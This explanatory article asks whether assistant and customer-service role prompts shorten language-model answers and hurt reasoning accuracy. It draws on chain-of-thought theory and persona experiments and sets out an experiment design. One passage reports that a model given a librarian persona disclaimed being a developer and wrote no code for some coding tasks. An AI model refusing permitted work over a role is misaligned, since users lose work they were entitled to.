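# Assistant-role prompts, answer length and reasoning accuracy in language models

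## What an assistant role is, and why a short answer might be a worse one

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, put the average at about 1.3 tokens per word for the GPT models they tested. Developers who build a product on such a model place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. These instructions often begin with a sentence that tells the model who to be, called a role prompt or persona prompt. The role may be a subject expert, such as a tax lawyer, or a character, such as a pirate. An assistant role makes the model a helper or service agent. The best-known wording is "You are a helpful assistant", which Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really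 Helpful*, reported as part of ChatGPT's default system prompt.

Short replies suit most products of this kind because providers usually charge by the token and a customer asking about a refund doesn't want a long answer. But there is a suspicion that a model cast as a service agent may answer briefly, as a busy agent does, and that on a hard problem it may leave out steps it needed to get the answer right. These steps, written between the question and the final answer, are called the working, or chain of thought.

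### Where the role prompt sits

A chat model receives the conversation as one long string of tokens. OpenAI (2025) published the layout for its gpt-oss models in a guide to the harmony format. The string is a series of messages, each labelled with its source. The system message comes first and contains a fixed identity line (ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI), some dates, and a line that sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The developer message comes next and, despite its name, holds what most people call the system prompt. In one of the guide's examples, it reads "You are a helpful shopping assistant". The user's message follows, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

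The model processes the role before the question, and every token of the reply can depend on both. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. A developer's request for short answers therefore outranks a user's request for a full explanation.

OpenAI also uses the word "role" for the label on each message. Whatever the model writes is labeled "assistant", even when the developer has written no role prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of models' internal activations, linked the default Assistant persona of chat models to a single direction in those activations, and found that certain prompts and some ordinary conversations push a model away from it. An experiment that compares "You are a helpful assistant" with an empty system prompt is therefore comparing an explicit assistant with an implicit one,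 so a small difference between them would not be surprising.

The guide also splits the model's output into channels. One contains the reply shown to the user. Another contains the reasoning trace, which is the working that a reasoning model has learned in training to write before it replies. The effort setting controls how much of this reasoning the model does. This setting is separate from the role prompt's wording, so a developer can change either without changing the other.

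### Roles that come with a word limit

A role prompt assigns the model an identity. A brevity instruction, such as "answer in under fifty words", explicitly requests a short answer. The prompts that developers copy often combine the two.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends setting a role and gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", which contains no instruction about length. The opening of the sample prompt in Anthropic's customer-support guide doesn't contain one either. It gives the model the role of Eva, a friendly and knowledgeable assistant who welcomes an insurance company's customers. Another Anthropic sample, for a business assistant named AcmeBot, adds a request for a "professional, concise tone". Software Mansion's *DEFAULT_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, which a software library uses when the developer doesn't provide a prompt, describes a "knowledgeable,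 efficient, and direct AI assistant", asks for concise answers, and ends "Don't return too much text." If replies get shorter under that prompt, its requests for brevity are a much likelier cause than the word "assistant".

Some roles imply an answer length without stating it. An earlier Anthropic page described role prompting as a way to get "a CFO's brevity or a copywriter's flair". Length also depends on the model's defaults. OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra to revisit instructions like "be concise", because that model already writes more concisely than its predecessors. Anthropic, by contrast, says Claude Opus 5 gives longer replies by default than earlier models. The same prompt can therefore affect the two models quite differently.

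### The claim, and a refund that tests it

Suppose a shop sells mugs at $18 each and gives 25% off if the goods the customer keeps total more than $60 at list price. A customer buys four mugs and pays $54, which is the $72 list price minus an $18 discount. The customer then returns one mug and asks the shop's support bot how much money to expect back.

The quick answer divides $54 by four and offers $13.50. It is plausible and it agrees with the receipt. The working goes differently:

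1. The customer keeps three mugs, which cost 3 × $18 = $54 at list price.
2. $54 is not more than $60, so the discount lapses.
3. The customer owes $54 for the three mugs and has already paid $54.
4. The refund is $0.

If the bot answers "$13.50" in a friendly sentence, it costs the shop money. If it answers "$0" without showing the working, the customer will probably reply angrily. But if the customer asks when the shop closes on Sunday and the hours are in the system prompt, "5 p.m." is a complete answer, and showing the working would not improve it.

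The claim under test is that the assistant role shortens the output, that shorter output contains less written reasoning, and that less written reasoning lowers accuracy. Answer length is a mediator here, meaning a variable through which a cause acts. The claim requires all three steps, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

The first fails if the role leaves length unchanged or increases it. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) gave people assistants with different personalities. Responses averaged 146 words for an extraverted assistant, 115 for a neutral one and 90 for a conscientious one. Compared with the neutral assistant, one assistant role lengthened replies and another shortened them.

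The second link fails if the missing words were not part of the reasoning. For example, a support reply can lose its greeting, apology and offer of further help and still contain all four lines of the mug calculation. The link also fails if the model worked out the answer in a reasoning trace that the role did not affect.

Third, a model may not need the working it drops. Renze and Guven asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reason step by step, with and without an added request to be concise. The request, together with a shorter worked example, cut the length of responses by about half. GPT-4's accuracy did not fall measurably, but GPT-3.5 lost 27.69% of its accuracy on mathematics problems. These are old models, but the results show that the effect of shortening answers can depend on the model. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports a newer case from programming, in which an engineer persona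 with a minimalist style reduced the output of Anthropic's Opus by 33%, and the share of correct solutions fell from 0.92 to 0.90. That loss is small, but the result did not meet the standard the experiment had set in advance for declaring "no cost".

A role might also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to length. *MathChat* (2023), a study of models solving mathematics problems, found that adding "You are a helpful assistant" to a plain prompt doubled its success rate. The same sentence slightly lowered the accuracy of a method in which the model writes a program to compute the answer, from 37.67% to 35.82% on the hardest problems. It is hard to explain by length alone why the sentence helped with one prompt and hurt with another.

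### Why writing the steps down can help

There is a good theoretical reason to take the third link seriously. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, giving each one information from the positions before it. A model can therefore perform a great many operations in parallel to produce a single token, but the number it can perform one after another depends on the number of layers. That number is the same for a question about opening hours as for a question about refunds.

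Writing gets around this limit, because each new token joins the input for the next one. Let *x* be the prompt and *f* the function that takes a text and returns the next token. With a dot for "followed by", the text after *k* + 1 rounds is

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

After *k* rounds, the model has run all its layers *k* times, and each run could use the results of the earlier ones. Once "3 × $18 = $54" is in the text, comparing $54 with $60 is one easy step. A model that has to open its reply with the amount must price the three mugs, check the threshold and calculate the balance in one pass. The order matters as much as the length, because an explanation that comes after "$13.50" cannot improve a figure the model has already written.

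In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how the number of written steps affects which problems transformers can solve. They let the number of steps grow with the input length, *n* tokens, and asked which problems some transformer could solve for inputs of every length.

| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
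|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of circuits of constant depth |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Any task for a finite-state machine, and anything else a simple computer does in about *n* operations |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is a task that such a machine can do. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer cannot do some of these tasks on long inputs without writing out steps. With written steps, it can use a simple method of writing down the current state, looking up the next symbol, and writing down the new state.

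The row for log *n* is relevant to short answers because, for an input of 1,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is only about ten. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem that so few steps would help solve. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Ten tokens with two possible values each allow only 1,024 sequences of intermediate steps. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, so writing the steps out gains nothing.

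Li and colleagues also treat the arithmetic more realistically, with every number rounded to a fixed precision after each operation. Under that restriction, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. The proof assigns one token to each gate. The model looks up the gate's two inputs in the text so far, computes the output and writes it down. The next gate reads that value as plain input, so the depth resets to zero however long the calculation behind the value was.

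This also explains the result of an older experiment, in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as its working would have been. The model did no better than one that answered at once, because the dots contained no intermediate results.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on four artificial tasks. One of them, addition on a clock face, splits easily into parallel parts. Experts believe the other three have to run in sequence: combining a series of shuffles of five objects, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit. On the shuffles, models that wrote no working scored around 20% in most settings, the same as guessing among five objects. With working, even models with few layers did well. To test whether the working helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers ran a control in which models received the intermediate results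 as training targets but did not get them back as input. The models with real working beat the control on all three sequential tasks, by the widest margin when they had few layers.

### From theorems to trained models

None of this proves that a support bot will get the refund wrong. The theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, a proof that no transformer can solve a problem in a given number of steps also applies to trained models, but showing that one can solve it doesn't guarantee that training will find that transformer. Li and colleagues' small models did learn to use their steps, but the researchers had designed the correct working for every training example and scored the models on predicting each token of it with the correct earlier tokens supplied. A commercial model has to produce its own working, so an early mistake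 can affect later steps.

The limits also apply to inputs that grow without bound. The mug problem has only four numbers, so a large model with many layers may well solve it in one pass. Similarly, transformers in Li and colleagues' experiments learned clock-face addition, which the fixed-precision theorem rules out for long enough inputs, because the test inputs were short enough for the arithmetic's precision.

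Theory has since moved somewhat closer to practice. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assumed an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that lets positions collect information from one another. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list a newer proof that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any computer if there is no limit on the number of steps they write. They still describe connecting such results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

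The extra computation doesn't have to appear as text, either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews transformers that run their layers in a loop, which lets them take more sequential steps without writing anything. The theory therefore supports a narrow version of the third link, in which cutting the visible reply should reduce accuracy when a problem needs many dependent steps, the model can't take those steps elsewhere, and the words cut held their results.

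### The tests that measure accuracy

Experiments on length and accuracy mostly use public sets of questions with known answers. None of the sets below is about customer service, though the mug refund example would fit reasonably well in the first. The strongest models now answer nearly every question in the older sets correctly, so a harmful prompt may barely lower their scores.

- **GSM8K** holds about 8,500 word problems in school arithmetic, most of which take between two and eight steps.
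- **MATH-500** is a selection of 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- **MMLU** covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options per question. Many of its questions test recall, which puts them closer to the opening hours than to the refund.
- **MMLU-Pro** is a harder successor with up to ten options per question and more problems that call for reasoning.
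- **GPQA Diamond** consists of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen because specialists answered them correctly and most skilled outsiders, even with web access, did not.

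## Measuring whether the role shortens the answer

The role's effect on answer length is the easiest part of the claim to test, because a program can count tokens without checking whether the answer is right. Asking the same model the same questions under five different system prompts is enough.

| Name | System prompt |
|---|---|
| Empty | None |
| Assistant | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Service | A customer-service role that doesn't mention length |
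| Neutral | Text as long as the service prompt, with no role and no instructions |
| Service, brief | The service prompt plus "Answer in under fifty words." |

The comparison between the service and neutral prompts matters most, because they are the same length but only the service prompt assigns a role. Comparing the neutral prompt with the empty one shows the effect of having any system prompt at all. The brief version shows how large the role's effect is relative to that of a word limit. If the word limit cuts replies by 60% and the role alone cuts them by 3%, the developer knows to edit the word limit rather than the role.

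*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) includes a prompt that is usable for the service role because it doesn't mention length. The prompt, one of twenty base prompts in the paper, begins "You are a customer service-style assistant. Be polite, patient, and solutions-oriented." It then instructs the model to acknowledge the request and guide the user through next steps. A call-centre prompt in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) is unsuitable because it also specifies "2-3 short spoken-style sentences".

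Neutral text is hard to write. The librarian in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* began as a neutral control, with a biography as long as the engineers' but no engineering in it, and it lowered one model's scores more than any other persona did. A paragraph about the history of a building is safer than one about a person, but it may still have some effect, because irrelevant context can shorten a reasoning model's trace. The experiment therefore still needs an empty prompt for comparison. Experimenters should print the full string the model receives, because a template can fill in a missing system prompt. The standard template for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, adds a line that ends "You are a helpful assistant."

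### How many runs, and what to count

A model usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same prompt produces replies of different lengths. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 16 times on two small open models. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, Qwen-2.5-7B's replies typically fell about 28 tokens from the median for their question, or 11.5% of that median. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, two replies to the same prompt differ in length by about 16% on average. Comparing one reply with the role to one without it therefore wouldn't reveal whether the role shortens answers by a tenth.

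The same prompt can also produce a few replies that are much longer than the rest. Wang and colleagues ran some prompts 100 times, and for the six they chose as illustrations, the longest reply was roughly two to four times the median. One long reply can therefore raise the average a lot. Taking the median of five runs per question under each prompt gives a steadier figure.

The experimenter should keep the temperature (which controls randomness), effort setting and output limit the same throughout, and should mix runs of the five prompts together instead of finishing one prompt before starting the next. White and colleagues point out that providers sometimes change the model behind a service without notice. If that happened between running the empty prompt on Monday and the service prompt on Tuesday, the change would look like an effect of the role.

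The visible reply and the reasoning trace need separate counts because the output-token total that providers report can include text the user never receives. In the librarian experiment, under a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 returned 3,472 visible characters for 1,272 reported tokens (2.7 characters per token), and GPT-5.5 returned 1,569 characters for 1,208 tokens (1.3 per token). The two models divide text into tokens differently, which explains some of the gap, but GPT-5.5 probably also generated tokens that did not appear in the reply. A role might shorten the reply and lengthen the trace, and the total would not show either change.

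Within the visible reply, the tokens before the final answer first appears are worth counting separately, since an explanation that follows the answer can't have improved it.

### Refusals and cut-off replies

Refusals and replies that hit the output limit belong in separate counts, because refusals are short for reasons unrelated to concise reasoning and the full length of a cut-off reply is unknown. But excluding these replies from the length comparison can distort it if they are more common under one prompt than another, as they were in the librarian experiment.

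Six GPT-5.5 completions, all on the same task, reached the 4,096-token limit and returned no text. Four used a persona called Maya, a thorough engineer, and none used the neutral baseline. When these six are excluded, the Maya persona appears to reduce GPT-5.5's token count by 22%. Including the four Maya completions at 4,096 tokens each shrinks the reduction to about 4%, so most of the apparent reduction came from excluding the persona's longest outputs.

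Medians also help with cut-off replies. With five runs per question, two can hit the limit without changing the median, as long as the experimenter records them at the limit instead of deleting them. Maya's four cut-off replies all came from the five runs on one task, which is too many for this method. In that case, the experimenter should either raise the limit and rerun the question under every prompt or drop the question from all of them.

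### The paired length ratio

Answer length is likely to vary much more between questions than between prompts, so the calculation compares answers to the same question under different prompts. The table below contains invented figures for five questions. Each length is the median of five visible replies, in tokens.

| Question | Neutral | Service | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug refund | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
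| Train timetable | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Recipe scaling | 80 | 84 | 1.05 | +0.05 |
| Loan interest | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Paint for a room | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | −0.22 |

The calculation uses natural logarithms so that a halving and a doubling cancel out. For question *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the logarithm of the service length divided by the neutral length. With *m* questions, mean *d̄* and standard deviation *s*, the typical ratio and its 95% interval are

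ratio = exp(d̄),  interval = exp(d̄ ± t · s/√m).

The multiplier *t* is 2.78 for five questions and close to 2 for a hundred. Here *d̄* is −0.185 and *s* is 0.160, which gives a ratio of 0.83 and an interval from 0.68 to 1.01. The best estimate is that the role shortens replies by 17%, but the data are also compatible with a cut of nearly a third or no cut. A hundred questions with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to between 0.81 and 0.86.

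Pairing the answers by question greatly reduces the standard error. It would be about four times as large if the experimenter treated the two columns as unrelated samples, because a loan question takes more words than a recipe under any prompt. The total falls from 850 tokens to 684, or 20%, which differs slightly from the typical ratio because the longest answer shrank most. The total is more useful for estimating a bill, while the typical ratio better describes how the role affects the answer to an ordinary question.

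The 25 runs per prompt are not 25 independent pieces of evidence, because they include repeated runs of the same question, such as five of the loan question. Accounting for this can make a large difference, as it did in the librarian experiment, which produced 480 completions from only 12 tasks. In the planned analysis, the personas' effect on correctness differed between the two models with a *p*-value of about 0.00000004, meaning that chance alone would hardly ever produce so large a difference. Allowing for the grouping of runs by task raised the value to 0.116, which is weak evidence. The evidence for the corresponding difference in visible length remained strong after the same adjustment.

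### A calculator that stopped explaining

For an early experiment reported in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wrote 401 arithmetic expressions, ranging from single-digit sums to logarithms. They gave these to ChatGPT with no system prompt and with "You are an accurate calculator," a role that implies a bare answer. ChatGPT tended to explain its calculation without the role but gave only the answer with it. The researchers described this change without counting tokens, so its size is unknown, but its direction is consistent with the claim that the role shortens the answer.

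With the calculator role, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 74% to 75%. Out of 25 problems in each group, it got only two more right in irrational numbers, one more in trigonometry and one more in logarithms. It got one fewer right in long expressions with brackets, 16 instead of 17.

Even these gains may not come from better arithmetic. Without the role, ChatGPT sometimes treated *e* as an unknown variable and gave no number. On logarithms, it explained its method, and the researchers thought these explanations might have caused errors in their parser, the program that extracts an answer from each reply. The parser ignored numbers in parentheses and took the last remaining number, so it would have recorded 10 for a correct reply that ended with a remark about "base 10".

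Another result from Yuan and colleagues fits that suspicion. When they asked ChatGPT to solve each problem step by step, with no role, overall accuracy fell to 66%. Accuracy fell most on irrational numbers, from 64% to 28%, and logarithms, from 56% to 28%. Parsing errors would produce that pattern, but so would reasoning that led the model to misinterpret *e*.

The long expressions are the part of this test most like the mug refund, since each needs several dependent steps. ChatGPT sometimes worked through them and sometimes answered at once, and the researchers found that its immediate answers were very likely to be wrong. A loss of one problem in 25 is consistent with the worry about brevity but much too small to confirm it. The more useful lesson is that every question should end with the same request for a marked final answer, placed in the user's message so that it is identical under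 all five system prompts.

### Engineers and a librarian

The most carefully controlled length figures come from programming. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* compared a neutral system prompt with three personas, each described in a biography several paragraphs long: Maya, a thorough engineer; Ron, a minimalist engineer from small startups; and Linnea, a research librarian. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI, each attempted 12 tasks five times under every prompt. Correctness was the share of automated tests that the code passed.

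| Model | Persona | Visible length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Neutral | baseline | 0.92 |
| Opus 4.8 | Maya, thorough engineer | +16% | 0.87 |
| Opus 4.8 | Ron, minimalist engineer | −30% | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.8 | Linnea, librarian | −20% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | Neutral | baseline | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | Maya, thorough engineer | −3% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ron, minimalist engineer | −25% | 0.96 |
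| GPT-5.5 | Linnea, librarian | −9% | 0.95 |

A role can clearly change answer length by a lot, and the same role can affect models differently. The Maya role made Opus write more but barely changed the length of GPT-5.5's answers. Longer answers also weren't consistently more accurate. On Opus, Maya's answers scored slightly lower than Ron's much shorter ones, though neither engineer's score differed reliably from the baseline.

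Ron's biography describes his writing as short, which complicates what looks like the best evidence that an identity alone can shorten output. It includes the sentence "The code you write is usually shorter than your teammates" and adds that his review comments are short too. Neither sentence is an instruction, but a model could easily treat them as one. To separate the effect of the identity from the effect of these sentences, the researchers would have needed to test Ron without the sentences and the sentences without Ron, but they did neither.

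Linnea's biography has no such hint, since it doesn't mention code or length. But her output on Opus was shorter partly because some replies didn't attempt the task. In 55 of 60 replies, Opus included a disclaimer, such as being a librarian and not a software developer, and 12 replies contained no code. Those 12 scored zero on correctness, so the other 48 must have averaged about 0.84. If the 12 had matched the baseline, Linnea's overall score would have been about 0.86, so the refusals account for roughly 0.18 of the 0.25 she lost. The refusals were also included in the average length, and the published averages don't show how much of the 20% cut came from them and how much came from briefer answers. GPT-5.5 never refused in character under the same biography.

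These figures are also hard to apply to reasoning problems. Programmers mostly ask for code, and the code is the final product. When Ron's version of a function is 30% shorter, the model may have reasoned just as much and written a more compact function. In the mug refund, by contrast, nearly all the text apart from the final figure is either working or polite phrasing.

### An assistant prompt that shortened code

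Wang and colleagues tested a fixed system prompt that assigned an assistant role, using 500 programming problems from MBPP, a beginners' Python set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each problem 16 times, eight with the prompt and eight without. The prompt usually shortened the output and often made its length more consistent from run to run. They showed the change in graphs but gave no average percentage.

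Wang and colleagues took their prompt from an earlier study, *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the system prompt for MBPP opens with "You are a helpful coding assistant." It then requires step-by-step reasoning between one pair of tags and Python code between another, and forbids any text outside them. If Wang and colleagues used this version, as seems likely, the format is a more likely cause of the shorter output than the role, because the ban on text outside the tags removes introductions, usage examples and closing remarks.

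The same prompt explicitly asks for reasoning, so the total output can get shorter while the reasoning, which matters for accuracy, stays intact. The experiment did not measure the reasoning section separately. The baseline is also uncertain. If the runs without a system prompt used Qwen2.5's standard template unchanged, their input already described the model as a helpful assistant, and the experiment compared two assistant roles that differed mainly in format.

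Xie and colleagues' prompts for other tasks show that the word "assistant" does little by itself to determine the length of an answer. For questions about long documents, they told the model it was "an intelligent assistant" and asked it to answer "accurately and comprehensively", which if anything encourages a longer reply. Their prompt for GSM8K has no role, only the tags.

### Roles that made answers longer

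Expert roles can also make answers longer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked each question four times: once with a neutral instruction, once with a one-line expert role such as "You are an expert economist", and twice with detailed roles picked from a library of 38, using a different search method each time. With both search methods, the detailed roles made the answers "substantially longer", though the researchers gave no figures for the increase.

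The added text was mostly caveats, specialist terms, structured recommendations and wider context. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers on five-point scales with no indication of which prompt had produced them. With the better of the two search methods, adding a role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed, at 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one. A patient who asks about chest pain may want the extra caution, but in the mug refund problem, a paragraph on the general principles of consumer law would make the answer longer without adding any reasoning steps.

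These roles have the same kind of confound as Ron's, but in the opposite direction. Ron's biography hinted at short output, and the output was short. Xiao and colleagues designed the detailed expert prompts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, which both take up space, and the output was correspondingly elaborate.

Giving a model a persona usually lengthens its replies in everyday conversation too. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) compared reply lengths for four models on two sets of dialogues, with and without a description of the character the model was to play. The full description increased average length in 15 of 16 comparisons, including those where the user's remarks had nothing to do with the character. GPT-4.1's replies to one set of these unrelated remarks were 31% longer. The exception was DeepSeek-chat,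 whose replies to one set of related remarks were about 10% shorter. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) also found that answers written under a persona were systematically longer.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given a model a customer-service role, set it reasoning problems with known answers and reported the length of its replies. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the suspicion that started this inquiry. The roles that have been tested include a calculator, a startup engineer and a cardiologist, none of which closely resembles a support agent.

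White and colleagues have data that could settle part of the question. They generated 240,000 conversations with six models, using 40 system prompts, including their customer-service role and a concise one. But they wanted to identify an agent from its conversation, so they had no need to compare reply lengths across roles. Their topics are bookings, returns, complaints and attempts to persuade a friend, so few replies can be checked against a correct answer. They also capped each reply at 512 tokens, which could cut off the longest ones.

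The existing results don't justify a confident guess about whether the role shortens or lengthens the answer. The clearest reductions in length came from prompts that hinted at short output, restricted the format or implied a bare answer. A support agent's role has cues for both shorter and longer answers. Real agents are often brisk, and the model has presumably read many of their chat logs. But they also greet, apologise, confirm the request and offer further help, and the wording from White and colleagues includes explicit instructions to do some of this. The total length could easily rise while the reasoning gets shorter, so the number of tokens before the final answer matters.

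The experiment would need only 5,000 replies (five prompts, each run five times on 200 questions), most of them a few hundred tokens long. If the role's effect varied from question to question as much as it does in the invented table, 200 questions would be enough to estimate the length ratio to within about 2%.

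## Finding out why a role changes length

If a service role cuts replies by 17%, the right fix depends on the cause. If the prompt also asks for concise answers, deleting that request should restore the length. If the model is playing a character who doesn't do maths, the prompt should say that the character does. If the model is imitating live chat, it needs a different kind of role, and if it writes less after any long prompt, it needs a shorter role description. All four explanations could be true of the same prompt, but they predict different results when a developer changes one part of it.

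### The role calls up a kind of text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text before it. It learned those probabilities from documents in which certain words go with certain kinds of writing. For example, "Thanks for contacting support!" usually begins a chat in which the agent types a line or two at a time. If this explanation is right, a service role shortens replies by making them resemble service chat.

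The role could act on how the reply begins, on how it continues, or on both. Let *x* be the question, *r* the role, *c* the first few tokens of the reply and *y* the rest. Then

p(c, y | r, x) = p(c | r, x) · p(y | r, x, c).

Suppose that replies beginning "Sure" average 60 tokens and replies beginning "Let's work this out" average 180. If a neutral prompt produces "Sure" 30% of the time and the other opening the rest of the time, the average reply is 144 tokens. If a service role raises the share of "Sure" to 70%, the average falls to 96. The role has cut the average length by a third without changing what follows either opening.

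In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested how much the opening of a reply matters in base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. They supplied the first two tokens of each reply and let the model write the rest. Without these tokens, the open model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of MATH-500 and wrote about 4,800 tokens per problem. When the reply began with a paragraph break and "Okay", it solved 78% and wrote about 6,700 tokens per problem. A version of the model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, solved 75%.

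Different openings also led to different styles. After "Okay", the model deliberated, and 97% of 2,000 replies contained self-checking phrases. After "To", it wrote like a textbook, and only 5% contained them. "Answer" led to short answer lines. The researchers compared the model's internal activations with those that training documents produced. "Okay" moved the activations towards those for synthetic reasoning traces, "To" towards those for mathematical exposition, and "Answer" towards those for short question-and-answer pages.

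In a late stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with "Okay". To test whether this data caused the effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout and repeated a shortened version of that stage. Before the edit, starting a reply with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy, partly because the model tended to invent problems about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it gave 37.2%, about the same as "Okay".

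Another edit is closer to a role prompt because it concerns words in the prompt rather than the reply. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then rose from 6% to 17%, and accuracy with "Think step by step" was 15%. An instruction can therefore get much of its effect from the training documents it appeared in, whatever its words mean. If "customer service agent" mostly appeared next to two-line replies, it could shorten answers in the same way.

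These results don't show that it does. The models had no chat training, and the researchers found no effective opening for another base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also think the effect may be unusually strong in models whose training data repeatedly pairs the same few openings with reasoning. Longer replies also aren't always more accurate. With some openings, Olmo wrote about twice as much as it did with "Okay" but was less accurate than with no opening supplied.

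A role prompt comes well before the end of the answer, so its influence has to last if it is to change the answer's length. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that a single token can have a lasting influence. They used three small reasoning models, whose traces usually begin with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". Traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be much longer. The researchers took the first 200 tokens of such a trace, changed only the first token, and let the model continue. The table gives the average number of further tokens on GSM8K problems.

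| Model | Original first token | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

Accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 3.1 percentage points. The opposite change lengthened traces: the smallest model wrote 510 further tokens instead of 48, but Distill-Qwen-7B wrote only 75 instead of 43. On programming problems, replacing a long opening with a short one shortened the rest of the trace by only 5% to 13%.

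Liu and colleagues also looked for where in the trace the first token mattered. At most positions, it hardly affected the model's next-token probabilities. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the first token at these positions, the gap in length between "Okay" and "First" traces shrank by 51% to 96%. Blocking that attention at every third position affected more of the text but closed less of the gap. An early cue can therefore keep influencing a few decisions much later, such as whether to check the result or stop. All three models learned from the traces of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so other families may behave differently.

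Some evidence also goes against a strong version of this explanation. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists prompt edits that did and didn't control a model's behaviour. For OpenAI's o4-mini, changing the audience or context without mentioning length was among the edits that failed to control length. A role is a change of context, so a role alone might have little effect on the length of o4-mini's answers.

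The most direct test is to keep the agent's duties the same and change the medium. One prompt describes an agent who answers customers by live chat, a second describes one who answers by email, and a third describes the writer of the shop's help pages. If the role changes length by leading the model to imitate a kind of text, the chat prompt should give the shortest replies. With an open model, the developer can also start each reply with the same few words under the service and neutral prompts. If the difference in length disappears, the role was changing length through its effect on the opening words. If the difference remains, the role also affects the rest of the reply.

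### The prompt asks for a short answer

Explicit requests for brevity usually shorten a model's output. They did so for almost all the models tested in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025). In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a 100-word limit cut reasoning length by 32.2% on average.

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* lists vague terms such as "brief" among the edits that led to inconsistent answer lengths in o4-mini. Numerical limits also often failed when they were close to the length the model would have written anyway. A developer therefore can't assume that the word "concise" in a prompt explains a shorter reply.

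System prompts in commercial products rarely contain only a role. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and found that most of the text was operational specification, such as instructions about tools and output format. Comparing a prompt like this with an empty one measures the combined effect of dozens of instructions, and the role may be only one sentence of the prompt.

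Some of those instructions shorten the working without mentioning length. The call-centre prompt in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, which asks for two or three sentences, also tells the agent to acknowledge the customer's situation and then give the solution "right away", which leaves no room for working before the answer. This was harmless in the study because the researchers used the prompt only to rewrite existing answers. If a developer copied it into a bot that has to work out refunds, the model would have to solve the problem under the same restrictions.

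To separate the role's effect on length from the word limit's, the developer needs four prompts: the role with and without the word limit, and neutral text with and without it. The five prompts in the length experiment already include three of these, so the developer only has to add neutral text with the word limit. The figures below are invented median lengths in tokens.

| | No word limit | Word limit |
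|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 150 | 75 |
| Service role | 135 | 66 |
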